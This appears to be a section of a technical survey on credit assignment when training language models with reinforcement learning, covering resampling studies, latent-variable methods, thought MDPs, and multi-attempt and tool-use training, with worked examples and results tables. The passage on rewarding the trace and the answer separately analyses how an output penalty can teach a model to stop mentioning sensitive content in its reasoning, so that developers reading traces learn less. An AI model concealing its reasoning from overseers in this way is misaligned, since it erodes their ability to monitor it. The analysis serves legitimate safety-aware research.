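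The wording of a step is a poor guide to its effect. In one trace, the model wrote that it might have made an error in the problem setup, and its chance of reaching its final answer didn't change. When it later wrote that the error might be in the coordinates of point A, the chance rose from about 52% to 94%. Language models asked to pick out the consequential steps did better than a simple baseline but fell far short of the best score possible given the noise in the measurements. A judge trained for the task came close to that limit on wrong answers but not on correct ones. The task may be hard partly because a step's advantage depends on what the particular model would otherwise have done, which the text of a single trace doesn't show.

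### Replacing a sentence

In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) studied 20 traces from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, one correct and one incorrect for each of ten MATH problems. The traces averaged 144 sentences. For each sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 that started just before it, so the model wrote a new sentence in its place. They then discarded the continuations whose new sentence meant much the same as the old one and compared the two distributions of final answers.

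Discarding near-copies turns an advantage into a replacement effect. In the table of three choices above, 95% of new attempts at the routine calculation would repeat it, so including them hides how badly the alternatives do. But discarding them can leave few samples, and the researchers warn that estimates from fewer than ten are unreliable.

Sentences that set out a plan or expressed doubt, including those that went back on an earlier idea, changed the final answer most. Sentences that recalled facts or carried out calculations had less effect. A second model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, showed the same pattern. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first reasoned that five digits of four bits each make 20 bits, but the correct answer is 19 because the first bit is a leading zero. The model's expected accuracy fell until sentence 13, where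 it proposed converting the number to decimal, and then rose steeply.

An older way to measure importance is to interrupt the model after each sentence and make it answer immediately. By that measure, calculations matter most, and the proposal in sentence 13 appears to have no effect because the model hasn't yet done the conversion. The resampling result is more relevant for training, since the model usually does the calculation once it has chosen the plan.

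Du and colleagues agree only in part. In their correct traces, expressions of doubt often mattered too, but in thinking mode calculations also often did. They counted how often a step had a large advantage, whereas Bogdan and colleagues averaged the effects of replacing steps, so the two rankings needn't match.

Bogdan and colleagues also examined the model's attention heads, the components that draw information from earlier text. Some heads focus on a few sentences, and the researchers scored each sentence by how much attention it received from those heads. In a separate test, they blocked all attention to one sentence at a time and measured how much the later text changed. The effects found by resampling had an average rank correlation of 0.22 with the attention scores and 0.20 with the blocking effects. The second correlation was 0.34 for sentences fewer than five apart.

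These correlations are positive in nearly every trace but weak, partly because the resampling is noisy. They also concern a sentence's influence on later sentences, not on the final answer, so they don't confirm which sentences decide whether the model is right.

### What a comparison can identify

All of these experiments return to a point in a trace and compare what happens next. Chenchen Zhang's survey, *From Reasoning to Agentic*, sets out when such a comparison measures a cause. Let $a$ be what the model did at some point and $a'$ an alternative drawn from a reference distribution $q$. The quantity of interest is

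$$\Delta(q) = \mathbb{E}\big[R(\text{after } a) - R(\text{after } a')\big]$$

with both branches starting from the same state. If the experimenter restores that state exactly and uses the same model, scoring rule and sampling procedure in both branches, the average difference in reward is an unbiased estimate of $\Delta(q)$.

The value of $\Delta$ depends on the choice of $q$. It is the advantage if $q$ is the model's own distribution, and the replacement effect if $q$ excludes anything similar to $a$. A claim that a step "caused" the answer is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the alternative.

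Without a restored state, logs may not reveal even whether an action helped or hurt. Zhang's proof uses a hidden fair coin $Z$. The recorded text is always the same, the agent takes action 1 when $Z$ is 1 and action 0 when $Z$ is 0, and it always succeeds. Two different worlds would produce exactly these logs:

| Hidden $Z$ | Action taken | Reward | Reward for the other action, world A | Reward for the other action, world B |
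|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

In world A, action 1 always succeeds and action 0 would succeed half the time, so choosing action 1 raises the expected reward by 0.5. In world B it lowers the expected reward by 0.5. More logs wouldn't help tell the two worlds apart, because the worlds differ only in what would have happened after the actions the agent didn't take.

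This is a serious problem for agents, because their tools and web pages can have states that the text doesn't record. It matters much less for a model reasoning alone, since the text so far determines its next-token distribution, apart from numerical error, and a trainer can sample the alternatives.

The survey covers 69 papers published up to July 2026 and audits 42 of them. Of the audited papers, 32 proposed a way to deal with intermediate steps that are hard to check, and 19 dealt with limits on replaying a trace exactly. The audited papers are not a random sample, so these counts don't describe the whole field. Zhang ranks comparisons from a restored state as the strongest evidence, and treats critics and process reward models as predictions until someone checks them against such comparisons.

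### Noise from re-reading the prefix

Even for text, the usual way of restoring the state is slightly inexact. While a model writes, the software caches intermediate results for every token. Most researchers restart a trace by giving the model the text again, which recomputes those results. The recomputation does the additions in a different order, so rounding changes the probabilities slightly.

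Matteson (2026), in *Re-feeding Is Not Replaying*, measured how results on grade-school math problems from GSM8K change when the model re-reads the text instead of continuing from the original cache. Where the model's top two tokens were close in probability, he compared the token it had written with the best alternative, using four continuations of each. He ran this comparison twice from the original cache and once after the model re-read the text, with the same random seeds each time. The sign of the token's effect (positive, negative or zero) differed between the two cache runs in 15.1% of cases, and between the first cache run and the re-reading run in 33.8%. Across six configurations, re-reading added 14 to 28 percentage points of disagreement, or 7 to 21 under a stricter way of counting.

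Most of the disagreements were between zero and a nonzero effect. After re-reading, the effect switched between positive and negative in only 3.9% of all cases. The errors also showed no consistent direction, so averages over many tokens are largely unaffected. The disagreements probably arise because rounding makes the continuations diverge, which exposes sampling noise that the shared seeds would otherwise hide. With only four continuations, two independent measurements would disagree in about two-thirds of cases even with perfect arithmetic if both tokens led to success half the time.

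The noise does affect studies that select individual "critical" tokens. When Matteson selected tokens with an estimated effect of at least 0.5, the set chosen from the cache and the set chosen after re-reading shared 68% of their combined members, compared with 84% for the two runs from the cache. Software that always does the additions in the same order removed every disagreement in the one configuration he tested, but it ran somewhat slower. Increasing the sample to 16 continuations per token also raised the overlap after re-reading to 90%, although that run covered only ten problems.

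## Models that draw the boundary of an action elsewhere

The sequential and single-action models both treat the trace as something the language model does. One can instead count only the answer as an action and treat the trace as private computation on the way to it. Other researchers change how much of the trace the state includes, or treat each attempt at a problem or each exchange with a tool as one action. Some of these choices change the objective of training as well as how noisy it is.

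### The answer as the only action

If only the answer counts, a trainer cares about the total probability of reaching it by any route. With $c$ for a trace and $a^*$ for the correct answer, that probability is

$$\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x) = \sum_c \pi_\theta(c \mid x)\,\pi_\theta(a^* \mid x, c)$$

Statisticians call an unobserved quantity like $c$ a *latent variable*. The sum has too many terms to compute, but a trainer can estimate it by sampling traces. Maximizing this probability is ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for the right answer, while maximizing its logarithm is *maximum likelihood*, the usual objective when a model learns from examples.

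Phan, Hoffman and colleagues (2023), in *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference*, chose to maximize the logarithm of the probability of the correct answer $a^*$. If each trace $c$ leads to exactly one answer, the gradient of this logarithm is the average of $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x)$ over the traces that lead to $a^*$. Every token in a successful trace therefore gets the same credit, so treating the trace as hidden computation does not identify which parts of it helped.

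Successful traces are hard to get for difficult problems. The Google researchers' method, TRICE, stores one trace per problem, initially generated from a prompt that reveals the correct answer. In each round, the model writes a new trace without the hint, which replaces the stored one if its answer is right. The model then trains on the stored correct trace. A problem that the model solves one time in fifty can therefore contribute to every update, although the stored trace may be old.

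Phan and colleagues trained a medium-sized PaLM 2 model by adjusting a short sequence of input vectors instead of its weights. The table shows accuracy on BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 difficult reasoning tasks, and on GSM8K. STaR is an earlier method that fine-tunes a model on its own successful traces. Rejection sampling draws several new traces each time and keeps the correct ones.

| Method | BIG-Bench Hard | GSM8K |
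|---|---|---|
| Answers without traces | 70.4% | 19.4% |
| STaR | 62.0% | 53.5% |
| Rejection sampling | 64.6% | 77.9% |
| TRICE | 72.8% | 74.7% |

The paper's conclusion lists rejection sampling among the methods that TRICE beat, but TRICE beat it only on BIG-Bench Hard, not on GSM8K. Training on traces written by people reached only 58.6% on GSM8K. Phan and colleagues suggest that much of this training goes toward imitating how people phrase their reasoning.

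They had also tried training a second model to write traces when given the correct answer. At first its traces shrank until they were empty. With more careful tuning, it reasoned much as the original model would, including the mistakes, and then appended the correct answer. In one run, the two models' distributions differed by 0.61 nats over the reasoning and by 42.5 nats over the final answer. A trace written to fit a known answer may contain no better reasoning than an ordinary one. *Coupled Variational Reinforcement Learning for Language Model General Reasoning* (2025) mixes traces written with and without access to the answer.

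### How much a hard problem counts

Taking the logarithm multiplies each problem's gradient by $1/p$, where $p$ is the model's chance of solving it. *Maximum Likelihood Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows how to approximate this with a small change to REINFORCE. The trainer samples $N$ responses and adds up the gradients of the successful ones, then divides by the number of successes instead of by $N$. On average, this multiplies the ordinary gradient by

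$$\frac{1-(1-p)^N}{p}$$

When $N=1$ this equals 1, which corresponds to standard reinforcement learning, and it approaches $1/p$ as $N$ grows. For a large group, GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives $1/\sqrt{p(1-p)}$.

| Method | Solved 1% of the time | Solved 50% | Solved 99% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected reward | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| GRPO | 10 | 2 | 10 |
| New method, 16 samples | 15 | 2 | 1 |
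| Maximum likelihood | 100 | 2 | 1 |

Unlike GRPO, the new method gives almost no extra weight to problems the model has nearly mastered. In mathematics experiments, it used test-time samples up to 20 times more efficiently than GRPO, given a perfect verifier to pick out the correct answer. The method changes how much each problem counts, but credit within each response remains uniform.

### Training without a checker

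A program can't check a long proof the way it checks a number. *Beyond Verifiable Rewards* (Tang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) uses the latent-variable view to train models on such problems. Its algorithm, JEPO, samples a trace and then computes how likely the model is to write the reference answer after it. The trace's reward is the log of that probability. JEPO also trains the model directly to write the reference answer after its own trace.

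For ordinary reinforcement learning, they prove that replacing the 0 or 1 reward for a sampled answer with the model's probability of answering correctly never makes the update noisier. If the model answers correctly 70% of the time after a certain trace, the reward is always 0.7, rather than 1 in 70% of samples and 0 in the rest. The benefit is small when a trace ends by stating its result, because the probability is then close to 0 or 1. The update also still varies with which trace is sampled.

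JEPO's reward is the average of a logarithm, which is a lower bound on the logarithm of the average. The gap between them can change which policy scores higher. Suppose one policy writes two kinds of trace equally often, and gives the correct answer a probability of 0.9 after one kind and 0.001 after the other. A second policy always gives it a probability of 0.3. The first is right 45% of the time and the second 30%, but their average logs are −3.5 and −1.2, so the second gets the higher reward. Averaging the probabilities of several traces before taking the log tightens the bound. In this example, the two policies score about the same with four traces, and the first scores higher with more.

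Tang and colleagues used four in their main comparisons. On MATH, Llama 3.1 8B did about as well on held-out problems when trained with this version of JEPO as with reinforcement learning from a checker. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter model on a dataset where the checker couldn't verify at least 40% of the answers. JEPO improved faster than the checker-based method when a language model helped judge the answers, and combining the two methods worked well on both measures.

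For proofs, the only evidence is that JEPO made the reference proofs in a test set more likely than supervised training did. Nobody checked whether the model's own proofs were valid. Likelihood and accuracy also don't always rise together. When Tang and colleagues trained with the checker, accuracy rose but the likelihood of the reference answers did not, probably because the model had learned to write equivalent answers in other forms.

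Too much direct training on the answer can also make the trace irrelevant. On short-answer problems, Tang and colleagues got the best results with a small weight on the part of the update that trains the answer directly. They suspect that a large weight taught the model to memorize answers regardless of what the trace contained. On proofs, a large weight worked better.

### When thinking pays

A trace can also be a series of actions that affect only the agent. Hanna and Corrado (2025), in *When Can Model-Free Reinforcement Learning be Enough for Thinking?*, define a *thought MDP*, in which the agent has an environment state $s$ and a thought state $\tau$. At each step it takes either an environment action, which can earn a reward and change $s$, or a thought action, which changes only $\tau$ and earns nothing. For a language model, thought actions are the tokens that the scoring program discards,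 such as everything inside R1's thinking block. (Samanta and colleagues use the same name in their reset paper for a different model, whose actions are whole reasoning steps.)

Hanna and Corrado prove that an optimal agent never thinks. If it takes $k$ thought actions before acting, its reward arrives $k$ steps late and is worth $\gamma^k$ as much. It would do better to take the eventual action immediately. Thinking can pay only while the policy is still imperfect. When an improvement step replaces an environment action with a thought action, the new thought state $\tau'$ must satisfy

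$$\gamma\, v_\pi(s,\tau') > v_\pi(s,\tau)$$

In words, the current policy must do better after the thought than before it, by enough to make up for the delay. The agent therefore needs a useful behavior that the thought can trigger. In one example, an agent in a row of ten positions walks away from the goal in one thought state and toward it in the other. After one round of improvement, it learns to switch thought states and then walk to the goal. After ten rounds, it walks straight there without thinking.

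This result applies only partly to language models. The proof requires a discount factor below 1, but language model training nearly always uses exactly 1, so delaying the reward by thinking longer doesn't reduce its value. The proof also assumes that the policy can learn the best action for each state separately. A transformer does a limited amount of computation per token, so there may be problems it can't answer without first generating intermediate tokens. Hanna and Corrado leave agents with limited capacity to future work.

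To test whether language models meet the condition, they asked 11 models to add five four-digit numbers. Accuracy was between 0% and 7.2% when the models answered directly, and between 28.5% and 96.1% when the prompt also contained the partial sums. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, for example, went from 5.1% to 96.1%. At $\gamma = 0.999$, a gain of that size would justify about 2,900 thought tokens.

The experiment shows that a good thought state is valuable, but not that the models can reach one, because the researchers supplied the correct partial sums and left only the last addition. For thinking to emerge in training, a model must sometimes write correct partial sums itself.

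Hanna and Corrado tested that part in a small grid world. They pretrained an agent to go to the bottom right corner after outputting "A" and to the top left after "B", then rewarded it only for visiting both corners in that order. The agent learned much faster when it could output the two letters, and by the end it typically wrote "A", walked to the first corner, wrote "B" and walked to the second. An agent without pretraining learned nothing, with or without the letters.

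### Different rewards for the trace and the answer

Once a trainer distinguishes the trace from the answer, it can reward them differently. Standard training doesn't. As Tang and colleagues write it out, the update for one response has two terms with the same coefficient:

$$(R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(c \mid x) \;+\; (R-b)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid x, c)$$

A penalty on the answer therefore also changes the trace. Suppose a prompt contains a password and the developer deducts 1 point if the answer reveals it. Nobody scores the trace, which mentions the password half the time. The answer reveals the password 80% of the time when the trace mentions it and 20% of the time when it doesn't.

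The average penalty is 0.5. A trace that mentions the password has an average credit of $-0.8 + 0.5 = -0.3$, and one that doesn't has +0.3. The model learns to stop mentioning the password while it reasons. This could unintentionally make traces less informative for a developer who reads them to find out what the model is considering. A better critic wouldn't prevent this and would only make the model learn faster, because −0.3 is the exact advantage of mentioning the password.

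The obvious remedy is to leave the penalty out of the first coefficient. The trace then gets credit only for the task, while the answer gets credit for the task minus the penalty, compared with the average after the same trace. After a trace that mentions the password, an answer that reveals it gets −0.2 from the penalty, and one that doesn't gets +0.8. The model learns to keep the password out of its answers whatever the trace contains.

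The drawback is that the update no longer maximizes a single total reward. If the penalty were for an unsafe medical dose, the model might need to reason differently to avoid it, and the split would remove the incentive to do so. The separation is also incomplete, because the same weights produce both parts and behavior learned in answers can spread to traces. Using separate networks for the trace and the answer would prevent that but take more computing resources.

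### A state of limited size

In the usual sequential model, the state grows with every token, and a transformer's attention computation grows with the square of the length. Aghajohari, Chitsaz and colleagues (2025), in *The Markovian Thinker*, limit the state instead. (Several of them also worked on VinePPO.)

Their training environment, Delethink, lets the model write a chunk of up to 8,000 tokens. It then deletes all of the reasoning except the first 100 or so tokens, which may contain a plan, and the last 4,000. The model continues from the original question and the remaining text. Five chunks allow 24,000 tokens of reasoning, although no more than about 8,000 are in context at once. Anything the model needs later has to be in the text that is kept, so training rewards it for writing useful notes before each deletion.

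On competition mathematics, science questions and code, a 1.5-billion-parameter R1-Distill model trained this way matched or slightly beat one trained with the full 24,000 tokens in view. It also kept improving when allowed to reason for longer than in training, while the other model leveled off. A version trained with a limit of 96,000 tokens scored 49% on the 2024 AIME, with solutions averaging 36,000 tokens. The researchers estimate that training with traces averaging about 95,000 tokens would take 7 months on one H100 chip, compared with 27 months for the standard setup.

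R1-Distill models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters recovered most of their usual performance in this environment before they were trained in it. This suggests that their traces don't depend much on reasoning from many thousands of tokens earlier.

Delethink changes the state but still assigns the same credit to every chunk. The limited state could let finer credit assignment use less compute. Once the software deletes a passage, the passage can affect the answer only through the text that survives. A critic would never need to read more than one chunk, and sampling continuations from a late point would require restoring only a few thousand tokens. The better coverage results require traces to meet again after they diverge, and the limited state wouldn't make that happen, because two traces would have to share 4,000 tokens word for word.

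### Uncertainty as part of the state

A *Bayes-adaptive* model adds the agent's beliefs about the problem to the state. The paper on BARL, a 2025 training method, uses this idea to explain why a model should reflect on its work.

Suppose exactly one of two methods solves a problem, and the model assigns probability 0.6 to method A. If it commits to A, it succeeds 60% of the time. If it tries A, checks the result and switches to B if A fails the check, it always succeeds, assuming the check is reliable. The check earns no reward by itself, but it changes the probabilities the model assigns to the methods and therefore what the model does next.

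This explains how reflection can be optimal even though Hanna and Corrado's perfect agent never thinks. Their agent's policy already specifies the best action in every state, whereas a model facing a new problem has no such policy. It also suggests that training on the same problems many times is risky, because once a model has memorized the answers, it has no uncertainty left to resolve and checking is no longer useful.

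The ordinary sequential model can represent all of this because the text so far contains everything the beliefs depend on. The single-action model can also represent it, as one long response that happens to contain a check. The Bayes-adaptive account mainly adds a reason to value steps that don't lead directly to the answer.

### Feedback between attempts

A verifier's verdict gives a model information it didn't have, whereas a model that checks its own work reads back text it wrote itself. A player who has three tries to guess a number from 1 to 7, and who hears "higher" or "lower" after each wrong guess, can always succeed by starting with 4. A player who must write down all three guesses in advance succeeds three times in seven. The single-action model, taken literally, describes the player who gets no feedback, because its one action depends only on the prompt.

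A trainer can still give one score to the whole exchange and get an unbiased gradient. The probability of the exchange includes the verifier's replies, but those don't depend on the model's weights, so they drop out of the gradient. However, the trainer then discards the verdicts on individual attempts.

Ildiz, Gozeten and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Correct*, make each attempt an action. The model gets up to $K$ attempts at a problem, and after a wrong one it reads a fixed message saying so and tries again. The goal is to succeed at least once. With two attempts that succeed with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, the chance of success is $p_1 + (1-p_1)p_2$, and its gradient is

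$$(1-p_2)\,\nabla_\theta p_1 + (1-p_1)\,\nabla_\theta p_2$$

Sampling already accounts for the factor $1-p_1$, because the model reaches a second attempt only when the first fails. The factor $1-p_2$ has to be added, because improving the first attempt matters less if the second would have succeeded anyway. Rewarding each attempt simply for being right omits this factor and gives the first attempt too much weight. The paper's method, CAL-GRPO, estimates the factor from the other responses in the group and multiplies by it.

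Suppose $p_1$ is 0.5 and $p_2$ is 0.8, so the model succeeds 90% of the time overall. The table shows the credit for the first attempt before GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

| What happened | How often | One score for the exchange | Each attempt scored alone | CAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First attempt right | 50% | +0.1 | +0.5 | +0.1 |
| First wrong, second right | 40% | +0.1 | −0.5 | −0.1 |
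| Both wrong | 10% | −0.9 | −0.5 | −0.1 |

Giving the whole exchange one score rewards most wrong first attempts, just as uniform credit rewards any mistake the model later corrects. A wrong first attempt still receives −0.1 credit on average, as with CAL, but the update is much noisier, with an average squared credit of 0.09 compared with 0.01. Scoring each attempt alone is consistent but weights the first attempt five times too heavily.

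The proof that CAL is unbiased assumes that the model's second attempt doesn't depend on what it wrote in the first. That excludes learning from a specific mistake, which is the main reason to show the model its earlier attempts. If a particular wrong attempt made the next one more likely to succeed, exact credit would reward that attempt more than other wrong ones, but CAL treats all wrong first attempts alike. The proof also doesn't cover the version used in the experiments, which divides by a standard deviation and rescales the weights.

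Ildiz and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B-Instruct on MATH and on text mazes. CAL-GRPO had the highest chance of success within two attempts, followed by scoring each attempt separately and then by giving the whole exchange one score. On MATH, the gain came mainly from better second attempts. Scoring attempts separately used the fewest attempts, so it may be the better choice when retries need to be limited. The MATH results come from single training runs, and only some of the maze experiments used five runs. Success within two attempts also assumes a verifier at test time, and verifying a MATH answer requires already knowing the correct one.

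A third task is structured much like the example of the two methods. The model must find a shortest path through a chain of states, and one of two states near the end, chosen at random, is a trap. A single attempt succeeds at most half the time. Two independent attempts succeed 75% of the time, but a model that takes the other route after a failure can always succeed. The success rate stalled at around 75% during training before improving further, and CAL-GRPO passed that point first. Scoring each attempt alone was the slowest method on this task, slower even than giving the whole exchange one score. Ildiz and colleagues suggest that this method penalizes failed first attempts even when they set up a successful second one.

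### Turns with tools

Tool use gives an agent much more frequent and richer feedback than a verdict of right or wrong. *From Reasoning to Agentic* cites a software engineering setup in which agents averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens per task. It describes such tasks as a partially observable MDP, in which each action is a whole turn and the agent sees only part of the environment's state. Credit assignment then involves identifying both which turns mattered and which tokens mattered within a turn.

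Agent tasks also allow a comparison that pure text doesn't, because different runs often reach the same situation, such as standing in front of the same closed fridge in a household task. GiGPO, an earlier method, groups turns that have the same observation and compares how the runs went from there. This works somewhat like a reset and requires no extra sampling, but it is less exact because two runs can reach the same observation after different histories. For example, one agent at the fridge may already have found the apple it needs, while another is still looking for it.

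*Granularity-Adaptive Credit Assignment for Long-Horizon LLM Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) mixes this turn-level advantage, $A^S$, with GRPO's advantage for the whole episode, $A^E$:

$$A_t = (1-\lambda_t)\,A^E_t + \lambda_t\,A^S_t, \qquad \lambda_t = \min(0.5 + 0.25\,c_t,\ 1)$$

Here $c_t$ is the average surprise (negative log-probability) of the tokens in the turn, divided by the average for the episode. A typical turn gets 75% of its credit from the turn-level comparison, and a turn at least twice as surprising as average gets all of its credit from that comparison. The method, GACA, uses surprise as an easily computed sign that the agent had a real choice to make. As with entropy, though, unusual wording can be surprising without affecting the outcome.

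The table shows success rates on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, for Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct.

| Source of credit | Success |
|---|---|
| Episode only | 85.9% |
| Turn only | 84.6% |
| Half and half | 93.1% |
| 25% episode, 75% turn | 92.4% |
| GACA | 96.9% |
| GACA with its weights shuffled among the turns | 88.5% |

Mixing the two kinds of credit raised the score by about 7 points over using either one alone. The further gain from adjusting the mixture for each turn is less certain. Shuffled weights have the same average as GACA's, so they should do about as well as a fixed mixture of 75%, but they scored 4 points lower. Either varying the weights at random lowers the score, or two training runs can differ by that much by chance. If the difference is chance, GACA's lead of 4 points over the best fixed mixture could be chance too. The main result comes from one trained model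 at its best checkpoint, evaluated three times.

The paper also compares GACA with published results for GRPO on models of the same size. GACA scored 96.9% on ALFWorld and 81.0% on WebShop, an online shopping task, while GRPO scored 72.8% and 56.8%. But the paper's own run with episode credit only, which is close to GRPO, reached 85.9% on ALFWorld. More than half of the 24-point gap there probably comes from differences in training and checkpoint selection, not from how GACA divides credit among turns.
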